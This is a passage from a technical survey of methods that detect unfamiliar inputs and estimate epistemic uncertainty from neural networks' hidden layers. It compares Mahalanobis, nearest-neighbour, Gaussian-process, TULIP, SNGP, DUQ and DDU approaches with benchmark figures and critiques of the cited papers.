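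Kim and Yoon chose α using validation images, some of which came from a dataset that also appears in the final test, so part of this small gain may not carry over to other data. For one network, they also tried a ratio-based version, which has no α to tune, and it did about as well.

### Mixtures and the problem of many dimensions

A single normal distribution per class is a poor fit if, say, the cats in the training set form separate groups of close-ups and distant shots. Postels and colleagues therefore fitted a mixture of five normal distributions to the activations of each predicted class. With πₖ as the weight of component k, the density for class c is

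p(z | c) = Σₖ πₖ N(z; μₖ, Σₖ).

They weighted each class by how often the network predicted it on the training data, p(c), and used the negative log-density as the epistemic uncertainty:

u(z) = −log Σ_c p(c) p(z | c).

The extra flexibility requires far more data. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, 50 components shared 40,000 training images, or about 800 each, in 512 dimensions. If each component had its own full covariance matrix and the true variance were 1 in every direction, random error alone would spread the estimated variances from about 0.04 to 3.2.

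In the direction with the smallest estimate, a new familiar image would have an average squared distance of 25 instead of 1. Summed over all directions, the squared distance would average about 1,430 for new familiar images, compared with 512 for the images used in the fit. A threshold based on the fitted images would therefore reject nearly every new familiar image. A single matrix estimated from all 40,000 images inflates the average by only about 1%, which helps explain why the simpler Mahalanobis model can perform better even when its assumptions are wrong.

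Extra dimensions can also hide an unfamiliar input, even with a perfect density estimate. If a mouse's tail puts it five standard deviations from the average in one direction, that adds about 25 to its squared distance. This makes the mouse stand out in two dimensions, but in 512 the squared distances of familiar images already have a standard deviation of 32, and the AUROC is only about 0.70. Using PCA to reduce the number of dimensions can remove the direction that distinguishes the mouse.

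According to Müller and Hein, attempts to use mixtures on already trained ImageNet models have so far failed. The clearest warning sign is a large gap between the scores of training images and held-out familiar images, and another is results that change when the mixture is refitted from a different random start.

For regression, where there are no classes, Postels and colleagues used a normalizing flow. This is an invertible network f that maps activations to a simple distribution p₀, so that

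p(z) = p₀(f(z)) |det ∂f/∂z|.

The regression version also took the predicted value as an input and averaged the density over possible predictions. On a one-dimensional curve with a gap in the training data, the uncertainty rose in the gap, as it did for an ensemble. That test had only 750 training points and one input variable, so it provides little evidence about larger regression networks.

### Nearest-neighbour distance

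Another option is to skip the density model and measure the distance to the training activations directly. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, divide each vector by its length and use the distance to the k-th nearest training vector as the score:

r_k(z) = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖.

This method makes no assumption about the shape of each class and needs no matrix inversion. Normalization was essential, lowering FPR@95 by 61 percentage points in one ImageNet network.

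Sun and colleagues found that nearest neighbours beat the Mahalanobis distance on a standard ImageNet network, with an FPR@95 of 54.7% compared with 87.4%. But Müller and Hein found the reverse when they normalized the vectors for both methods. Across their 44 models, FPR@95 averaged 48.9% for nearest neighbours and 34.9% for the normalized Mahalanobis distance. Much of the advantage that Sun and colleagues found may therefore have come from normalization.

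Unlike the Mahalanobis distance, an ordinary nearest-neighbour distance changes when an axis shrinks. In the two-axis example, with 2,000 training points and k = 50, the test point's distance is about 2.4, compared with 0.09 for a familiar point at (0.3, 0). After the second axis shrinks by a factor of 1,000, both distances are about 0.016. Rescaling every principal direction to the same variance before the search would fix this but also magnify directions that contain only noise.

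The score also depends on k, which Sun and colleagues set to 50 for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for ImageNet. If a class has fewer than k training examples, the k nearest neighbours of its images will include examples from other classes. The k-th neighbour may then be far away, making the images look unfamiliar. False alarms clustered in the rarest classes suggest that k is too large.

Distance is also a weak predictor of ordinary mistakes. In *Density estimation in representation space to predict model uncertainty*, Ramalho and Miranda (2019) tried to predict which ImageNet validation images a network would misclassify. The average distance to the nearest neighbours had an AUROC of 0.772, against 0.844 for softmax confidence. Counting how many neighbours had the predicted label worked better than distance (0.818). They suggest that many misclassified images lie close to the training data, in regions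 where the network cannot separate the classes.

### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process predicts a quantity from the training examples whose activations are most similar to the new input's, and its uncertainty grows as those examples become more distant. A kernel function k(z, z′) defines similarity. A common choice is s² exp(−‖z − z′‖²/2ℓ²), where ℓ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. If K contains the similarities between all pairs of training activations, k* contains those between the new input and each training activation, y contains the training targets and σ² is the noise variance, then

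mean = k*ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y

epistemic variance = k(z, z) − k*ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k*.

The total uncertainty is the epistemic variance plus the noise variance σ², which is the aleatoric part. Separating the two makes the method attractive for regression networks. For classification, Jimenez and Katzfuss point to Gaussian process probes, which place a similar model over classifiers that take one layer's activations as input.

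For a single training activation with s² = 1 and σ² = 0.1, the epistemic variance is 0.09 at that activation, 0.67 at a distance of ℓ and 0.98 at 2ℓ. It barely changes beyond 2ℓ, so the score can flag distant inputs but cannot rank them by distance.

The matrix K takes up most of the memory and computing time. With n training examples, an exact Gaussian process needs memory proportional to n² and time proportional to n³. Jimenez and Katzfuss use the Vecchia approximation, which bases each prediction on a small number of nearest neighbours in the layer. A user can then look up which training examples produced an estimate.

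A Gaussian process can ignore differences between inputs that the layer's activations preserve. Jimenez and Katzfuss use a kernel with a separate length scale ℓ for each coordinate, fitted to the training targets. If a coordinate does not help predict the target, the fit can give it a very large ℓ, and the uncertainty hardly changes with that coordinate. It is therefore worth checking for very large fitted values of ℓ and for an epistemic variance that is nearly the same for all inputs.

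### Scoring each unit separately

Neuron activation coverage avoids high-dimensional densities by building a separate histogram for each unit. Franke, Förster and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Neural Activation Coverage for Uncertainty Estimation*, extended it from classification to regression. For a unit with output a, the method computes

â = sigmoid(a · ∂L/∂a).

In a classifier, L measures how far the predicted probabilities are from uniform, so â reflects both the unit's activity and its influence on the prediction. For regression, Franke and colleagues replaced L with the Mahalanobis distance between the prediction and the average prediction. The unit's coverage is min(κ(â), r)/r, where κ(â) is the height of the unit's histogram at â and r is a cap. The layer's score is the average coverage of its units, and the inverse of that score is the uncertainty.

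The tests used ten small regression datasets, with unfamiliar data made by shifting the inputs by about four standard deviations. On six of the ten, the method's scores correlated better with unfamiliarity than those of an ensemble or Monte Carlo dropout. But on seven, its scores had the lowest correlation with the size of the error on familiar data. The method may therefore be suitable for detecting changed inputs but not ordinary errors. The evidence is limited because the shift was large and the method was tuned using similar artificial data.

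Separate histograms can miss unusual combinations of activations. If two units are always both high or both low in the training data, an input with one high and one low may look normal in each histogram, but its Mahalanobis distance would be large.

### Storage and speed

The amount of data each method must keep differs greatly. For 50,000 training images, ten classes and a layer with 512 dimensions, the approximate figures are:

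| Score | What it stores | Numbers stored |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | Ten means and one covariance matrix | 0.14 million |
| Five-component mixtures | 50 means and 50 covariance matrices | 6.6 million |
| Nearest neighbours | All training activations | 25.6 million |
| Exact Gaussian process | Similarities between all pairs of images | 1,250 million |

Fitting the Mahalanobis distance takes little compute. *TrustMix* (2026) describes the one-off matrix inversion as negligible compared with training the network. But scoring an image with it can be slower than using a nearest-neighbour search. In Sun and colleagues' ImageNet tests, the Mahalanobis method took 36 milliseconds per image, compared with 10 for nearest neighbours and 7 for softmax confidence.

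Ramalho and Miranda needed 5 GB of memory to store every activation for ImageNet, but a sample may be enough. When Sun and colleagues kept a random 1% of the training activations and reduced k from 1,000 to 10, the search added almost no time and FPR@95 was 54.3%, practically the same as with the full set.

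## Combining several layers

A monitor that reads several layers doesn't have to guess which one will respond to the next unfamiliar input, but it needs a rule for merging the readings. A poor rule can make the result worse than the best single layer, or even worse than the softmax output.

Combining layers makes more information usable. A simple distance may detect blur at one depth and an unknown animal at another, even if it cannot detect both at either depth. The combination does not add information in the strict sense; Benkert and colleagues show in an appendix that all the layers together contain exactly as much information about the input as the first layer does.

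### When combining beats choosing

Suppose a monitor reads one early layer and one late layer. On familiar inputs, each layer's score follows a standard normal distribution, and the two scores are independent. A sensor fault raises only the early score, by 3, and a new class raises only the late score, by 3. Very plain images, like the house numbers that looked too typical in Postels and colleagues' early layers, lower the early score by 3 and raise the late one by 3. Other inputs raise both scores by 2. If 5% of familiar inputs cause a false alarm, the monitor catches these shares of unfamiliar inputs:

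| Rule | Sensor fault | New class | Plain image | Both scores up by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early layer only | 91% | 5% | 0% | 64% |
| Late layer only | 5% | 91% | 91% | 64% |
| Sum of the two scores | 68% | 68% | 5% | 88% |
| Alarm if either score is high | 86% | 86% | 85% | 77% |

The early layer alone is the best choice when the user knows that only sensor faults will occur. Without that knowledge, raising an alarm when either layer's score crosses its threshold loses a few percentage points but avoids the worst results. Adding the scores works best when both layers respond slightly, but it fails when one layer ranks inputs in reverse order, because the two changes cancel.

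Adding more layers does not always improve detection. If a monitor reads 50 independent layers and only one responds to a fault, summing their scores catches 11% of faults, while raising an alarm when any single layer's score is high enough catches 49%. Scores from neighbouring layers are usually correlated, so they add less noise than independent scores would, but also less evidence. A few layers at well-separated depths are a better starting point than all of them.

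Scores from different layers also need a common scale before they are added. If the features of familiar inputs were exactly normally distributed, their squared Mahalanobis distance would have a standard deviation of about 11 in a layer with 64 units and 32 in a layer with 512, so the wider layer would dominate a plain sum. Standardizing each score with its mean and standard deviation on held-out familiar inputs corrects this.

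### The deep Vecchia ensemble

For regression, Jimenez and Katzfuss fit a separate Gaussian process to each hidden layer and merge the predictions. Their deep Vecchia ensemble leaves the network unchanged and works as follows:

1. Fit one Gaussian process per layer to the training targets, with its own length scales and noise variance.
2. Run a new input through the network once, and use its nearest neighbours in each layer k to calculate a predicted mean μₖ and variance σₖ².
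3. Merge the layers' predictions into one mean and one variance.

The merge is a generalized product of experts. It raises each layer's predicted density to a power βₖ and multiplies the results:

p(y) ∝ Πₖ pₖ(y)^βₖ, where the weights βₖ add up to 1.

If each prediction is a normal distribution, the merged prediction is also normal, with

σ² = 1 / Σₖ (βₖ / σₖ²)

μ = σ² Σₖ (βₖ / σₖ²) μₖ.

One version of the variance formula in the paper's appendix omits the inverse, so code based on it would report the highest variance where the layers' uncertainty is lowest. The appendix also recommends two different sets of weights in separate passages, one based on how much the training data reduced each layer's uncertainty and the other proportional to 1/σₖ², which matches the main text.

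The variances in this merge include each layer's noise, so the result measures total uncertainty, not just the epistemic part. Jimenez and Katzfuss also tried merging the noise-free predictions and then adding the average noise, but this gave worse predictive distributions on the two datasets they tested.

### Why a collapsed layer can dominate the merge

Suppose an unfamiliar input lies far from the training data in an early layer, and that layer's Gaussian process gives it a variance of 4. A late layer has collapsed the input into a group of training examples and gives it a variance of 0.1. With weights proportional to inverse variance, the early layer gets 0.25/10.25 = 0.024 and the late layer gets 0.976. The merged variance is

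1 / (0.024/4 + 0.976/0.1) ≈ 0.10.

The early layer's high variance has almost no effect on the result. Equal weights would not help much, since they give a merged variance of about 0.20. The formula already divides by each variance, so a layer with low variance dominates even before its larger weight adds to its influence.

Disagreement between the layers' predicted means does not increase the merged variance, because the variance formula does not contain the means. If the early layer predicts 10 and the late layer predicts 2, the merged prediction is 2.005 and its variance is still 0.10. A deep ensemble adds the spread of the means to the average variance, so it would give the same two predictions a total variance of 2.05 + 16 = 18.05. Jimenez and Katzfuss write that low agreement across layers should increase the uncertainty, but with inverse-variance weights their merge does not do this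 when the predicted means disagree.

There is an argument that collapsed layers get little weight. If a layer maps two training inputs with different targets to the same point, its Gaussian process can model the difference only as noise. For example, targets of 1 and 5 imply a noise variance of about 4 at that point. This noise raises the layer's predicted variance, which lowers its weight.

An experiment with an S-shaped surface shows the benefit of combining layers. The network had three hidden layers of two units each. Points with different targets were separate after the first layer but collided by the last. Merging all three layers gave a mean squared error of 0.018, compared with 0.065 for the network's own predictions.

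This argument covers only collisions between training inputs whose targets differ. In the example with variances of 4 and 0.1, the unfamiliar input collides with training inputs whose targets agree, and its own target is unknown, so the late layer's noise estimate stays low. The estimate can also stay low when collisions between training inputs with different targets are rare, because each Gaussian process has only one noise variance for the whole layer.

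A user can keep the merged mean as the prediction and monitor each layer separately. The user would then flag an input if its epistemic variance in any layer was unusually high compared with that layer's values for held-out familiar inputs.

### Results on regression and chemistry data

Jimenez and Katzfuss tested the method on the UCI (University of California, Irvine) regression benchmarks. Their main measure was negative log-likelihood, which is lower, and therefore better, when a prediction assigns a higher probability density to the true value. It can be negative.

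On five datasets, the strongest competitor was a deep Gaussian process, which feeds the output of one Gaussian process into the next. The layer ensemble had a better negative log-likelihood than the deep Gaussian process on three datasets and a worse one on two. The ensemble also made more accurate point predictions than the original network on three of the five.

Another experiment compared the merged prediction with each layer's own Gaussian process. The datasets were kin40k, which comes from a simulated robot arm, and bike, which records bicycle rentals. The table gives negative log-likelihoods averaged over three splits of the data.

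| Method | kin40k | bike |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | −0.857 | −4.361 |
| Layer 2 | −1.575 | −4.423 |
| Layer 3 | −1.723 | −4.504 |
| Layer 4 | −1.726 | −4.454 |
| All four layers merged | −1.810 | −4.469 |
| Ensemble of five networks | −1.716 | −3.516 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | −1.653 | −2.543 |

On kin40k, merging the layers beat the best single layer by 0.084. On bike, layer 3 alone did slightly better than the merged prediction, but the difference is smaller than the variation between splits. Merging is most useful here as protection against choosing a bad layer. A user who picked layer 1 on kin40k would have lost more than half of the achievable score.

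The comparison with the ensemble of networks is weaker evidence about the effect of merging. On bike, each layer alone beat that ensemble by a wide margin, so nearly all the advantage came from the Gaussian processes. On kin40k, layers 3 and 4 each roughly matched the ensemble on their own.

The chemistry tests used Chemformer, a transformer trained on 100 million molecules written as text strings and then trained further to predict chemical properties. Adding the Gaussian processes reduced the root-mean-square error from 0.57 to 0.35 on solubility, from 2.23 to 1.30 on the energy of dissolving in water, and from 0.73 to 0.60 on lipophilicity, a molecule's affinity for fats. Using 200 neighbours on the first two datasets and 400 on the third gave almost the same errors as using all the training data. That matters because the computation needed for each prediction grows with the cube of the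 number of neighbours.

These large gains do not show that several layers were necessary, because a Gaussian process fitted to the last hidden layer alone might have produced much of the improvement, and the results do not include one. The baseline for the energy dataset was also weak, since its error was consistently higher than in the original Chemformer paper.

Both sets of experiments used test data from the same source as the training data, so they show that merged layers can make good predictions on familiar inputs. They do not test whether a late layer's high confidence can conceal that an input is unfamiliar.

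A small example with handwritten digits suggests that a change in an input's apparent class between layers may itself also be a warning. The network had labelled a 9 as a 5. In the earlier of its two hidden layers, the image's nearest training neighbours were all nines, but in the later one they were a mixture of nines and fives. The image was also farther from its neighbours than a correctly labelled 8 was from its own, twice as far in the earlier layer and five times as far in the later one.

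### Internal classifiers in TULIP

TULIP, the method of Benkert and colleagues, uses such changes to decide how much each layer should count. It is designed for classification and needs no examples of unfamiliar data:

1. Attach small classifiers at regular intervals along the network and train them together with it. In a 50-layer residual network, there is one after every third residual block.
2. Hold out 10% of the training images and ignore their labels.
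3. For each held-out image, count how often the predicted class changes from one internal classifier to the next. Mark images with many changes as high-uncertainty.
4. Fit a logistic regression that predicts this mark from the internal classifiers' uncertainty scores. Its coefficients become the layer weights r₁, r₂ and so on.
5. For a new image, take the predicted class from the main network and the uncertainty from the weighted average Σ rₗuₗ / Σ rₗ.

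(The formula for marking images in the paper has its inequality the wrong way round, so that images with few changes count as uncertain. The surrounding text makes the intention clear.)

Each internal classifier ends in an approximate Gaussian process, which outputs one logit gₖ for each of K classes. Its uncertainty score is

u = K / (K + Σₖ exp(gₖ)).

With ten classes, TULIP's score is 0.06 when one logit is 5 and the other nine are 0. The score is 0.50 when all ten logits are 0, and 0.95 when all ten are −3. Softmax assigns 10% to every class in both of the last two cases. TULIP's score also depends on the overall level of the logits, so it can distinguish an even choice between familiar classes from a lack of evidence for any class.

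The held-out images are all familiar, which limits what the regression can learn from them. It gives more weight to layers whose scores rise on images that the internal classifiers tend to disagree on. An early layer might respond strongly to sensor noise, but this won't increase its weight if the held-out images contain no such noise.

### What TULIP's proposition guarantees

Benkert and colleagues support the design with a proposition about distances. If the first layer keeps different inputs apart, they state, a weighted sum of the distances in the layers can reproduce the distance between any two inputs:

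Σₗ rₗ dₗ(x, x′) = d(x, x′).

In the proof, each layer's distance is the input distance multiplied by one factor for each layer up to that point. Each factor measures how much its layer stretches or shrinks the distance between x and x′. The weights are then chosen so that the weighted total of these distances equals d(x, x′). But the factors depend on the pair of inputs, so the weights do too.

Fixed layer weights can't always recover the distances between inputs. Suppose two pairs of inputs are each 1 unit apart, and the second layer maps the two inputs in each pair to the same point, leaving only the first layer's distances. If the first layer places one pair 2 units apart and the other 1 unit apart, its weight must be 0.5 to recover the input distance for the first pair and 1 for the second.

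TULIP uses the same weights for every input, so the proposition does not guarantee that it preserves distances. Fixed positive weights give a weaker guarantee that if the first layer keeps two inputs apart, their combined distance is greater than zero. But this guarantee is about distances between pairs of inputs, and TULIP averages uncertainty scores, so a mouse and a cat can have different representations in every layer and still receive the same score.

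### TULIP's benchmark results

In 2024, TULIP performed well against other methods that run a network only once. The table gives AUROCs for 50-layer residual networks. CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C are corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and SNGP retrains the network with spectral normalization and a Gaussian process output layer.

| Training data | Unfamiliar data | Ordinary network | Ensemble of five | SNGP | TULIP |
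|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.721 | 0.738 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100-C | 0.903 | 0.914 | 0.928 | 0.936 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.927 | 0.943 | 0.976 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10-C | 0.832 | 0.828 | 0.821 | 0.868 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100-C | 0.680 | 0.680 | 0.707 | 0.738 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.859 | 0.857 | 0.900 | 0.955 |

TULIP needed about 1.5 times the memory of an ordinary network and roughly the same running time, while the ensemble needed five times as much of both. However, Benkert and colleagues trained TULIP for 400 passes through the data and the ordinary network for 200, which may explain some of the difference. They also did not compare TULIP with Mahalanobis or nearest-neighbour distances.

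Giving all internal classifiers equal weight lowered the CIFAR-10 network's AUROC on SVHN from 0.946 to 0.840, below the ordinary network's 0.927. Benkert and colleagues found that early classifiers respond to many details irrelevant to the task, so they give poor uncertainty estimates on their own. Equal averaging worked better for CLIP in Meza De la Jara and colleagues' tests, but their combinations always included the final layer, whereas TULIP's average leaves out the main output.

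The internal classifiers can also be added after a network has been trained. On ImageNet, with a trained 101-layer residual network, TULIP had an AUROC of 0.885 on corrupted images, compared with 0.867 for the ordinary softmax score and 0.877 for Monte Carlo dropout. With a vision transformer, the AUROC was 0.851 for TULIP, 0.822 for the softmax score and 0.839 for Monte Carlo dropout.

A different test on CT scans evaluated how well TULIP predicts misclassifications. The networks learned to recognize organs from scans in one plane, and the test set mixed scans from that plane and another. TULIP improved on the ordinary network in all six combinations, by 0.007 to 0.024. It appears useful for predicting errors as well as detecting unfamiliar inputs, though the gains are small.

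### One Mahalanobis distance across two layers

Layers can also be joined before scoring. A single Mahalanobis distance can then detect unusual combinations across layers, as it does across the units of one layer. Suppose a value from an early layer and a value from a late layer each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on familiar inputs, and their correlation is 0.9. An input with a value of 1.5 in one layer and −1.5 in the other is not unusual in either layer alone. The two separate squared distances add up to only 4.5, but the joint squared distance is 45.

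*Don't Collapse Your Features* (Ray, 2026) uses a joint distance of this kind in an 18-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10. The network averages the activations of its second stage (128 channels) and its fourth and last stage (512 channels) over all image positions, then joins the two sets of averages and passes them through a learned projection to 512 dimensions. The detector scales the resulting vector to unit length and measures its Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class.

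A small additional network computes the final score from the logarithm of that distance, the similarity to the closest class mean, and the predictive entropy. It learns from familiar images, random noise, and 5,000 house-number images.

The projection could undo part of the benefit. It feeds the classifier directly, so it becomes the new last hidden layer, and nothing in ordinary training makes it keep early-layer details that aren't needed to predict the labels. The paper's diagram instead shows the distance being calculated on the 640 joined values, before any projection. Anyone reproducing the method should test both arrangements.

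Ray also tested CenterLoss, a training penalty that pulls each input's representation towards the centre of its class. The table gives AUROCs from one training run of each version.

| Version | House numbers | Other CIFAR-100 classes | Noise | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both stages, no CenterLoss | 0.937 | 0.908 | 1.000 | 0.948 |
| Both stages, with CenterLoss | 0.916 | 0.896 | 0.998 | 0.937 |
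| Last stage only, with CenterLoss | 0.899 | 0.897 | 0.986 | 0.927 |
| Both stages, with CenterLoss, no house numbers in calibration | 0.922 | 0.891 | 1.000 | 0.938 |

Ray concludes that CenterLoss harms detection and that the two stages complement each other. Both conclusions are plausible, but the evidence is weak. Over five training runs with CenterLoss, the average AUROC ranged from 0.921 to 0.945, with a standard deviation of 0.0085. If runs without CenterLoss vary as much, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 0.012, which is the size of the gap the paper attributes to CenterLoss. The gain from adding the second stage is smaller, at 0.010. Adding it improves detection of house numbers and noise, but not of the new classes.

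The proposed explanation for the harm is also uncertain. According to Ray, CenterLoss compresses the space between classes, so unfamiliar inputs in that space look more typical. But the penalty acts on the distance from each input to its own class centre. In the experiment, the classes moved further apart relative to their spread, and the ratio of the distance between classes to the spread within them rose from 2.5 to 7.5. Tighter classes can make an unfamiliar input easier or harder to detect, depending on where the network places it, as the mouse example showed.

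In the paper's table of results, removing the house-number images from calibration raised the AUROC on house numbers from 0.916 to 0.922, so the detector did not need examples of house numbers to recognize them in this run. The paper's discussion contradicts the table by reporting a drop to 0.891, which is the table's figure for the CIFAR-100 classes.

The best version averaged 0.948, well above nearest-neighbour distance (0.897) and a five-network ensemble (0.883). Much of its lead over nearest-neighbour distance may come from the underlying network, which classified 93.1% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 87.1% for the network behind the nearest-neighbour score. The new detector also learned from noise and house numbers, both of which appear in the test. A fair test of combining layers would apply the same distance and calibration to one network, with and without the early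 stage, over several training runs.

### Giving deeper layers more weight

Wang and Ji (2024), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification For Pre-trained Neural Networks*, measure gradients, which indicate how strongly a small change in the network's weights would change its predictions. They reason that an unfamiliar input requires larger adjustments than a familiar one. Unlike methods that look for signals in early layers, theirs counts gradients from deeper layers more heavily, because they expect those gradients to be more closely tied to the patterns that separate classes.

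The weight for layer l is

aₗ = exp(λl),

where λ controls how quickly the weights grow. With λ = 0.3, the tenth layer counts about 15 times as much as the first. If λ is 0, all layers count equally, and as λ grows very large, only the last layer matters. The table compares AUROCs for these settings.

| Training data | Unfamiliar data | Equal weights | Chosen λ | Last layer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
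| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.902 | 0.907 | 0.882 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.896 | 0.903 | 0.899 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.814 | 0.873 | 0.867 |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN (scenes) | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.769 |

The chosen λ did best in all seven dataset pairs for which the paper reports the three settings, but never beat the better extreme by more than 0.006. Wang and Ji chose λ by its performance on their test tasks, so a user with no unfamiliar data to tune on might gain less. Shallow layers seem to add a little to the last layer, but weighting the layers equally can make performance noticeably worse, as it did for the network trained on CIFAR-100.

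Early activations may still carry a useful signal despite these results. In a fully connected layer, the size of the gradient for one input is the size of the activations entering the layer multiplied by the size of the signal backpropagated from the output. A gradient score therefore measures something different from the distance between an activation vector and the training data, and the layer weights that work best for one may not work well for the other.

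This dependence on the output also makes it harder to detect confident mistakes from gradients. Suppose a cat-and-dog classifier labels a mouse "cat" with a probability of 99.99%. The gradient for "cat" is close to zero. The gradient for "dog" may be large, but an earlier method that weights each class by its probability multiplies it by 0.0001. Wang and Ji use the square root of the probability instead, which raises the factor to 0.01. This reduces the problem, but the score still tends to zero as the softmax output approaches certainty.

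The full method, which also averages gradients over slightly altered copies of the input, had an AUROC of 0.881 on house numbers for a 152-layer network trained on CIFAR-100, compared with 0.534 for predictive entropy. Entropy's score is unusually low here. In Benkert and colleagues' tests, the ordinary network of the same depth had 0.851 on the same pair of datasets. For the CIFAR-10 network, the gap was smaller, with 0.923 for the full method and 0.889 for entropy.

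Scoring 1,000 images took 76 seconds with gradients and 3 seconds with entropy. The main reason to use gradients despite the extra time is that they require no training data. Someone who has the network's weights but cannot compute the class means or neighbours needed for a distance score can still use gradients.

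## Retraining the network so that its last hidden layer keeps the information

Someone who controls the training can try to prevent feature collapse instead of searching earlier layers for information that later ones have dropped. If the last hidden layer still separates the mouse from the cats, a simple distance or density computed there is enough, without choosing or combining layers. Several methods try to preserve this separation by adding a constraint or an extra task to ordinary training. They often detect OOD data well, but the constraint itself may contribute little to that, and some of the scores predict the model's mistakes poorly.

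### The two-sided distance condition

The goal is the condition that Jimenez and Katzfuss treated as an ideal when choosing a layer, now imposed during training. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, require it of the whole mapping h from the input to the last hidden layer:

L₁ ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L₂ ‖x − x′‖, with 0 < L₁ < 1 < L₂.

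The lower bound again requires sensitivity, and the upper bound requires smoothness, which helps the network generalize. Smoothness alone does not prevent collapse, because a network that maps every image to the same point is perfectly smooth.

Spectral normalization directly controls only the upper bound. The spectral norm of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. After each training step, the method estimates this factor and, if it exceeds a cap c, scales the matrix down so that it equals c. A layer with a cap of 1 can still erase information. For example, a matrix that keeps a point's first coordinate and sets the second to zero has a spectral norm of 1.

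Residual connections provide the lower bound. A residual block outputs x + g(x), so to erase the second coordinate, g would have to output its exact negative. If g can stretch differences between inputs by a factor of at most α, and α is below 1, it can cancel at most a fraction α of any difference:

(1 − α) ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖(x + g(x)) − (x′ + g(x′))‖ ≤ (1 + α) ‖x − x′‖.

For n blocks in a row, the two factors become (1 − α)ⁿ and (1 + α)ⁿ. With ten blocks and α = 0.1, a distance stays between 35% and 2.6 times its original size. With α = 0.5, the bounds widen to 0.1% and 58 times. A useful guarantee therefore needs a small α, which severely limits how much each block can transform its input.

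The caps are often too loose for the guarantee to apply. Jimenez and Katzfuss set theirs to 3, and with α = 3 the formula gives a negative lower bound for a single block. Liu and colleagues leave the cap adjustable because dropout and batch normalization, which rescales activations during training, also change how much a block stretches its input. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) extends the cap to batch normalization, which Liu and colleagues had left unconstrained.

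The choice of distance is also a problem. For images, ‖x − x′‖ usually measures differences between pixels, and shifting a photograph of a cat slightly sideways can change more pixels than replacing the cat's face with a mouse's. A network could therefore satisfy the condition and still place the original photograph closer to the one with the mouse's face than to the shifted one.

### DUQ, SNGP and DDU

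Deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ) comes from van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*. It gives each class a centroid e_c, a running average of the class's representations, and replaces softmax with the similarity

K_c(x) = exp(−‖W_c f(x) − e_c‖² / (2nσ²)).

Here f(x) is the feature vector, W_c is a learned matrix, n is the number of coordinates in a centroid and σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. The network predicts the class with the highest similarity, and if even that similarity is low, the input counts as uncertain. To prevent collapse, training adds a gradient penalty,

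λ (‖∇ₓ Σ_c K_c(x)‖² − 1)²,

which grows when the summed similarity responds too strongly or too weakly to changes in the input.

For a network trained on CIFAR-10, with house numbers as the unfamiliar data, the penalty raised the AUROC from 0.861 to 0.927 and lowered accuracy from 94.2% to 93.2%. Van Amersfoort and colleagues call their explanation for the benefit speculative, because the penalty does not control sensitivity in directions at right angles to the gradient. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so the penalty acts on one of 3,072 directions at each image.

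DUQ is also slow and hard to train. One pass through the training data took 103 seconds, compared with 21 for an ordinary network and 105 for an ensemble of five. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports that a 50-layer version did not reach reasonable quality on CIFAR-100 or ImageNet until spectral normalization replaced the penalty. *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (2024) instead makes the penalty unnecessary by building both bounds into the network's parameters.

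Liu and colleagues' method, the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP), combines spectral normalization with an approximate Gaussian process as the output layer. Its uncertainty grows with an input's distance from the training data, measured in the last hidden layer. Liu and colleagues also tested each change separately on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a text classifier that had to recognize requests outside its 150 known services. The image results are areas under the precision–recall curve, which, like AUROC, equal 1 for perfect separation.

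| Version | CIFAR-100 vs house numbers | CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 | Text requests (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.882 | 0.745 | 0.897 |
| Spectral normalization only | 0.879 | 0.745 | 0.922 |
| Gaussian process only | 0.876 | 0.746 | 0.941 |
| Both (SNGP) | 0.923 | 0.801 | 0.969 |

On CIFAR-100, neither spectral normalization nor the Gaussian process helped alone, but the two together (SNGP) scored 0.888, compared with 0.780 for an ensemble of ten networks. This suggests that a distance-based output sometimes needs a last hidden layer that preserves distances. On CIFAR-10, however, each change helped a lot on its own. With house numbers as the unfamiliar images, the ordinary network scored 0.781, spectral normalization alone 0.974, the Gaussian process alone 0.976 and SNGP 0.990.

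*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (DDU; Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) keeps the ordinary softmax output. It trains a residual network with spectral normalization and then fits one normal distribution per class to the last hidden layer. Low density indicates epistemic uncertainty, and high softmax entropy on a familiar input indicates aleatoric uncertainty. DUQ cannot make this distinction, because an ambiguous image that lies between two centroids is far from both. The table gives AUROCs for Wide-ResNet-28-10 trained on CIFAR-10.

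| Method | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.944 | 0.894 | 0.884 |
| DUQ | 0.937 | 0.859 | 0.868 |
| SNGP | 0.940 | 0.911 | 0.900 |
| DDU | 0.979 | 0.913 | 0.911 |
| Ensemble of five (entropy) | 0.977 | 0.921 | 0.901 |

DDU matches the ensemble with roughly the computation of one network. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introductory text, calls it considerably easier to implement than DUQ. The software library *probly* (2026) includes both methods.

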